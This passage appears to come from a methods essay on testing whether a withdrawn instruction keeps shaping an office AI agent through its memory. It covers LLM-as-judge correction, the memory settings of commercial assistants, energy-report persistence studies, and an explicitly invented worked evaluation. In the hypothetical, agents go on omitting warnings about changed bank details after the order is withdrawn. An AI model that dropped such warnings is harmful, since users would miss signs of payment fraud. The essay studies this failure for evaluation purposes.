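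*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a correction:

true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the denominator is 0.5, so the correction doubles both the difference and its standard error. The evaluator therefore needs about four times as many replies for the same precision. Sensitivity and specificity have to be estimated from replies that people have labeled, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected figures can become unstable when there are few labeled replies. Scoring the same replies twice can't replace human labels. Kaplan's judge gave the same label 98.5 percent of the time, but it could have made the same mistakes both times.

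The judge may also make errors at different rates for each agent. Suppose both agents omit 10 percent of warnings, but the cleaned agent still writes shorter replies, and the judge more often overlooks brief warnings. If the judge catches 90 percent of omissions in both sets but wrongly marks 5 percent of the twin's warnings and 10 percent of the cleaned agent's as missing, it will report omission rates of 13.5 and 18 percent, a residue of 4.5 points that comes entirely from the judge's errors.

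The evaluator can test whether the score depends on warnings rather than length by editing the twin's replies. Shortening the replies while keeping every warning should leave the score unchanged. If the score does change, the size of the change shows how much the measure responds to length. Removing only the warnings should change the score every time, and whenever it doesn't, the measure has missed the behavior it is meant to detect.

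To control for length, Tallam also plans to compare subsets of replies with similar lengths. This can introduce an error if the intervention itself shortened the replies. The office agent's longest replies after the order may be about the invoices it found most suspicious, while the twin writes replies of that length about routine ones. Comparing those replies would make the office agent look more careful than it is. Scoring whether each reply contains the warning, and reporting length separately, avoids this problem.

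## What can an evaluator conclude without access to the memory?

Most companies that use a commercial assistant cannot copy its memory store or edit the records in it. Suppose the office agent runs in such a product, and the manager wants to know whether the withdrawn order to act fast still affects the agent. The evaluator can read the agent's replies and change a few settings. A careful experiment can answer the manager's question and can often show that the effect comes from memory, but it usually cannot identify which record is responsible.

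### What each level of access can separate

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What this separates | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | Compare old conversations with new ones, and accounts that received the order with accounts that did not | Leftover session context from anything that outlasts a session, and effects of the order from changes in the work or the model | Whether memory, a file or a saved instruction carries the effect |
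| User controls for memory | Also run probes with memory on and off, and delete what the product lists | Effects that depend on the memory features from effects that do not | Whether a stored lesson or other retrieved text is responsible |
| Resettable accounts or snapshots | Also return an account to an earlier state and repeat the test | Variation in what the agent stores from variation in its replies | Which record is responsible, if the evaluator cannot open the snapshot |
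| Full retrieval logs | Also see which records entered each session context | Records that a probe retrieved from records that stayed dormant | Whether a retrieved record changed the reply, which takes a rerun with replacement text |

Real products mix these levels. According to Anthropic, Claude's searches of past chats appear in the conversation as tool calls, and its replies link to the chats it used, which gives an evaluator a partial retrieval log. Data exports for business accounts also contain memory entries, so an owner who cannot open a member's memories in the settings may still be able to read them in an export. The export does not show which entries Claude had in context for a particular reply.

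### What the off switches turn off

Ideally, the two probes would differ only in whether the agent can use its memory. The table compares the settings that come closest to this in three assistants, as described in OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* and Google's March 2026 help page on Personal Intelligence, the feature that lets Gemini draw on past chats and connected apps.

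| Setting | Uses existing memory | Can influence later chats | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT temporary chat, personalized | Yes | Only if the user saves it | Nothing else switched off |
| ChatGPT temporary chat, unpersonalized | No | Only if the user saves it | Drops custom instructions and plugins |
| Claude chat with memory off | No | Yes, if a later chat finds it by search | Does not search past chats |
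| Claude incognito chat | No | No | Keeps the user's styles and preferences |
| Gemini chat with Personal Intelligence off | No | Yes | Drops the user's instructions and connected apps |

ChatGPT's two kinds of temporary chat come closest to the ideal, but the unpersonalized one removes more than memory. If the order to act fast was still in the custom instructions, or if a plugin supplied the altered payment template, the office agent's warnings would return in the unpersonalized chat and the evaluator could wrongly blame memory. OpenAI also says it still uses earlier conversations in limited ways for safety in rare, high-risk situations, but this is unlikely to matter for invoices.

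Claude's settings turn reading from memory and writing to it off together, so an evaluator who wants to test Claude with its memory on has to use an ordinary chat, which may save something. For the run without memory, turning memory off for a single chat seems better than using incognito mode. Anthropic notes that for people with the newest version of Claude, incognito chats open in the previous version, where Claude cannot create files or run code. A difference between an ordinary chat and an incognito one could therefore come from the software rather than memory.

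In Gemini, turning Personal Intelligence off stops a chat from using past chats, but later chats can still use that chat. An evaluator who ran the no-memory probes first could therefore contaminate the later probes that use memory. Google recommends a temporary chat to anyone who doesn't want to save the activity.

### What deletion leaves behind

OpenAI advises users who want to remove a fact from ChatGPT to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first shared it, and then to clear the fact from the memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. These changes can take time to reach every part of the system. Turning memory off does not delete past chats, and ChatGPT may build new memories from them if the user turns memory back on. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT mention a fact less often but does not delete its source.

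Removing information from Gemini also takes two steps. Google explains that if a user only disconnects an app, Gemini may still find the information in a past chat, and if the user only deletes the chats, Gemini may find it in the app. Deleting an email or photo from a connected app may not affect Gemini until days later. An evaluator who tests Gemini an hour after a deletion could therefore mistake this delay for a lasting change in behavior.

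Pausing memory in Claude keeps the entries, while resetting it permanently deletes them. Search of past chats has a separate setting, so after a reset the office agent could still find the curt approvals it wrote during the fast fortnight.

The effect of a memory setting can also change. In August 2026, Anthropic warned that turning memory off for an organization would permanently delete every member's entries. By November, the same action left the entries in place. An evaluator who followed an August protocol in December would have paused the memory while believing they had erased it. In July, Google kept chats for up to 72 hours when a user had turned activity saving off, but an update will raise this to about two months, as McNeal (2026) reports in *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training*. A retained chat does not necessarily influence any reply. Because these policies change,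 evaluators should save the provider's documentation on the day of the test.

### Asking the agent what it remembers

Asking the office agent how the manager likes its replies is the quickest test, but it gives weak evidence, because the agent generates its answer like any other reply, from whatever records the question retrieves. Those records may differ from the ones it retrieves when handling an invoice, which might include forty curt approvals but not a note that the question would retrieve. An agent can also report a note correctly and still not act on it, as the pollen allergy example showed.

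The agent can also make things up. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes coding agents that, over long sessions, claim agreements with the user that were never made. An office agent that says "you asked me to keep things brief" may be inferring the request from the wording of the question.

Product labels are more useful than the agent's own account, but they also contain errors. Gemini usually labels replies that used saved information, but Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* warns that the label is sometimes wrong. OpenAI says ChatGPT's memory summary can omit details that seem less relevant and sources that the product does not display individually. A preference missing from the summary may therefore still affect replies.

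If the evaluator asks the agent about its preference, that question should come last, because asking it in an ordinary chat can create a new memory about caveats. The evaluator should also ask accounts that never received the order. If they report the same preference, the agent's answer is little evidence that the order had a lasting effect.

### Households that stopped getting energy reports

Economists have measured how interventions affect people's behavior after they end, without being able to inspect those people's minds. The American company Opower mails households a report that compares their electricity use with their neighbors' and suggests ways to save. *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions* (Allcott and Rogers, 2014) reports on an experiment with 234,000 households at three sites, in which a randomly chosen group received no reports. After about two years,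 Opower stopped mailing reports to a random third of the households receiving them.

This produced three groups of households: those that never got reports, those whose reports stopped, and those whose reports continued. The table shows the effect on electricity use in kilowatt-hours per day, compared with households that never got reports. A typical household used about 30 kilowatt-hours per day.

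| Site | Before the stop | After it, reports stopped | After it, reports continued | Share left, against the earlier effect | Share left, against continued reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.85 | −0.59 | −0.93 | 69% | 64% |
| 2 | −0.64 | −0.58 | −0.87 | 92% | 67% |
| 3 | −0.84 | −0.63 | −1.01 | 75% | 62% |

At site 2, stopping the reports reduced households' savings by a third compared with households that still got them. Measured against the earlier effect, the households seem to have kept nearly all their savings, because that comparison leaves out the further savings the other group made in the same period. The hysteresis ratio has the same weakness, since its denominator comes from an earlier date, when the agent had less in its memory and perhaps ran on a different model. Evaluators can avoid this by keeping the order in place throughout for a separate group of agents and using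 that group to measure the denominator on the same date as the residue.

These averages cover two to three years, during which the remaining savings shrank by 10 to 20 percent a year. Savings had faded four to eight times faster in the gaps between the first four reports. Repeated reports apparently made the savings last longer, perhaps because people formed habits or bought better equipment. Likewise, an evaluator who withdraws an order after one day could see its effect vanish and learn little about the effect of an order that stood for two weeks.

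Evaluators should copy two details of the study. In its first program, at site 3, Opower worried that neighbors would discuss the reports, so it assigned whole blocks averaging 88 households to one group or the other. No such spillover appeared, but agents that share a workspace could easily pass a lesson along through its files, so an evaluator should assign whole workspaces. About 2 percent of the households chosen for reports opted out, and Allcott and Rogers kept them in the treated group because removing them would have made the groups less comparable. An evaluator should similarly keep accounts in which the agent ignored the order.

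### Houses whose residents moved away

The withdrawal experiment shows that savings lasted, but not why. People might have learned to switch off lights, or they might have installed better bulbs. Allcott and Rogers moved survey answers from about 6,000 consumers to an appendix because the answers were self-reported, and relied instead on records of rebates and loans for efficient equipment. At site 3, about 48 in every 1,000 treated households had used these programs, compared with 44 in the control group. This difference explained only a small part of the savings. They concluded that the rest came from habits, smaller purchases that the records missed, or both.

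A house move can separate these two causes, because residents take their habits with them and leave most of their equipment behind. Brandon, Ferraro and colleagues (2026), in *Do The Effects of Nudges Persist?*, used 38 Opower experiments with 1.8 million homes. In 139,908 of them, the first resident moved out after the fourth report. The reports then stopped but the electricity meter stayed, so the researchers could compare electricity use in treated and control homes after new residents moved in.

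effect before the move = habits + equipment = −2.14%

effect after the move = equipment = −1.11%

About 52 percent of the effect therefore stayed with the house. The standard error is 13 points, so the true share could be from 26 to 78 percent. Even the low end is far above the 2 percent or less that the program records could explain. Door sweeps and light bulbs save electricity but seldom appear in rebate records, and a product's list of memories could likewise omit things that affect the agent's behavior.

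The calculation assumes that the reports did not influence who moved out or who moved in, and that the equipment stayed and kept working. Treated and control residents moved out at nearly the same rate, about 8 percent, which supports the assumption about who moved out. If some equipment left or wore out, the true share due to equipment is higher than 52 percent. If frugal people were drawn to treated homes, the share is lower. Brandon and colleagues could not directly test whether frugal people were drawn to those homes, because their data followed homes rather than people.

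They did find patterns that fit their explanation. In rented homes, where tenants can change little, the effect after a move was indistinguishable from zero. In homes with electric heating, where sealing a drafty door saves electricity, the reports had a larger effect, and most of the extra savings continued in the house after the residents moved out.

For the office agent, the account is like the resident and the workspace is like the house. If a fresh account in the old workspace also omits warnings, something in the workspace is the cause, such as the altered payment template. If the old account still omits them in a clean workspace, the cause moved with the account. The evaluator can run both tests without reading any memory records, whereas Brandon and colleagues could follow only the house.

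### A withdrawal test using only conversations

Suppose the product has no memory controls at all. The strongest design then uses many new accounts.

1. Open the accounts on the same plan, in the same region and with the same settings, and give each its own copy of the workspace.
2. Randomly assign half to receive the order to act fast. Give the others a placebo order of similar length and urgency, such as "put the invoice number at the top of every reply".
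3. Send every account the same tasks on the same days.
4. Withdraw both orders at the same time and in the same words, for example "please go back to your normal instructions".
5. Let ordinary work resume. Then open a new session in each account and run identical probes, alternating between the two groups.
6. Retire each account after its probes.

The placebo order controls for the possibility that receiving and losing any instruction changes what an agent stores. A withdrawal message that mentioned caveats would give one group a new instruction about the behavior being tested. Removing both orders at the same time gives the groups the same amount of later work and exposes them to the same model updates.

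The evaluator retires each account after probing it because, without a read-only mode, the probes may have changed its memory. Separate accounts with the same history can serve as copies. To measure behavior before, during and after the order, the evaluator would use a different set of accounts for each stage. An early probe can also affect a later one in the same session, so the evaluator should randomize the sequence of probes or give each account only one probe.

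An evaluator with a small budget can skip the earlier stages, because random assignment already makes the groups comparable on average. The evaluator can then estimate the residue from the difference between the groups at follow-up alone. The earlier stages are still useful for checking whether the order changed anything.

Accounts that look identical may still have different features. Gemini's memory summary, which lets users view and edit what Gemini remembers, was officially limited to paying adults in the US when it launched in November 2026. In *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, Keverenge (2026) found that it also worked on a free account abroad, in web browsers but not in the mobile app. Random assignment spreads such differences across both groups, but using the same kind of device for every account removes some of them.

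### A worked evaluation

The numbers in this example are invented. The office agent runs in an assistant with the same controls as ChatGPT. The evaluator opens 60 accounts and randomly assigns 20 to each of three groups. The first group receives the order to act fast, which the evaluator withdraws after two weeks. The second receives the same order and keeps it throughout. The third receives the placebo order, which the evaluator withdraws on the same day as the first group's order. At each stage, the agent answers 20 invoice probes per account in personalized temporary chats. At follow-up, it also answers 20 probes in unpersonalized temporary chats for each account whose order was withdrawn. The table shows the percentage of replies that mention the changed bank details.

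| Stage | Order withdrawn | Order kept | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the order, memory on | 80 | 81 | 80 |
| Last day of the order, memory on | 21 | 20 | 79 |
| Two weeks after removal, memory on | 52 | 16 | 79 |
| Two weeks after removal, memory off | 78 | Not tested | 80 |

With memory on, the accounts that had received the order give warnings 27 percentage points less often than the placebo accounts. If the evaluator counts each account as one observation, the 95 percent margin of error is about 13 points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

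Every probe ran in a new session, so leftover session context cannot explain the change. The placebo accounts did the same work on the same dates, so a model update or ordinary memory growth is an unlikely cause. The hysteresis ratio, measured against the accounts that kept the order, is 27/63, or 0.43.

With memory off, the difference is 2 points, with a margin of 6. The part that depends on the setting is

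(52 − 79) − (78 − 80) = −27 + 2 = −25 points

But the unpersonalized setting also removes custom instructions and plugins. The evaluator can read the custom instructions and finds them identical in every account. The workspace, which the agent reaches through a plugin, could still be the cause, so the evaluator swaps the workspaces and repeats the probes in personalized temporary chats.

| Account | With a workspace from the withdrawn-order group | With a workspace from the placebo group |
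|---|---|---|
| Order withdrawn | 52 | 54 |
| Placebo | 77 | 79 |

Changing the account makes a 25-point difference in either workspace, while changing the workspace makes a 2-point difference. Nearly all of the remaining effect follows the account, so it probably persists through memory.

In 11 of the 20 accounts whose order was withdrawn, the agent gives warnings in about 31 percent of replies. In the other nine it gives them in about 78 percent, like the placebo group. A general effect of having more text in memory would probably have lowered the rate a little in most accounts. This split looks more like the result of something the software saved in some accounts and not in others.

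At the end, the evaluator asks each account how the manager likes replies. Six of the 11 affected accounts mention speed or brevity, but so do four of the nine unaffected accounts and three of the 20 placebo accounts. From these answers alone, the evaluator would have missed five of the affected accounts.

The evaluator can conclude that the order caused a lasting change that depends on memory in roughly half of the accounts. This describes the order's effect on agents with this history, and the company's own agent could belong to either half. The evaluator can find out which by giving that agent the same probes. If the agent mentions the changed details in only 13 of 40 replies, it almost certainly belongs with the affected accounts, provided its work resembled theirs.

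### A result with two explanations

The affected accounts might contain a rule, such as "the manager wants decisive answers without caveats", which would be a stored change. Or they might contain only the curt approvals from the fast-paced two weeks, in which case the agent would be copying their style, which is a retrieval artifact.

It could help to add a group of accounts that do the same two weeks of work under normal instructions. Every morning for the next two weeks, the manager sends them the order to act fast but gives them no tasks, and then withdraws the order. These accounts have received the order many times but have no curt approvals to copy. If they also lost their warnings, a stored statement of the order would be enough to cause the residue.

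Suppose instead that they still give warnings in 78 percent of replies. This result would have two possible explanations. The more obvious one is that the approvals caused the residue, since it disappears without them. But a saved rule could also have caused it. The memory software might save a preference only after the agent has applied it in real work, in which case these accounts would have no rule either. Both explanations also fit the earlier results, because a rule and a set of old approvals would each move with the account and stop working when memory is off. Testing more accounts would make the percentages more precise without favoring either explanation.

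Deleting chats or memories may not show whether the agent was following a stored rule or copying past approvals. If the warnings return after the evaluator deletes the chats from the fast fortnight, the agent may have lost the approvals it was copying, or the product may have rebuilt a hidden summary from the remaining chats without the rule. Deleting the listed memories would be informative if it restored the warnings, but if it didn't, the evaluator would learn little, because the list may be incomplete. To separate the two explanations, the evaluator would have to replace the rule or the approvals with matched text inside the memory store.

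The company can still repair its agent without knowing which explanation is right. It can delete the listed memories and the chats from the fast fortnight in a random half of the affected test accounts, wait for the changes to take effect, and repeat the probes. If the warnings return only in those accounts and last through several weeks of ordinary work, the same deletions are a reasonable repair for the office agent.
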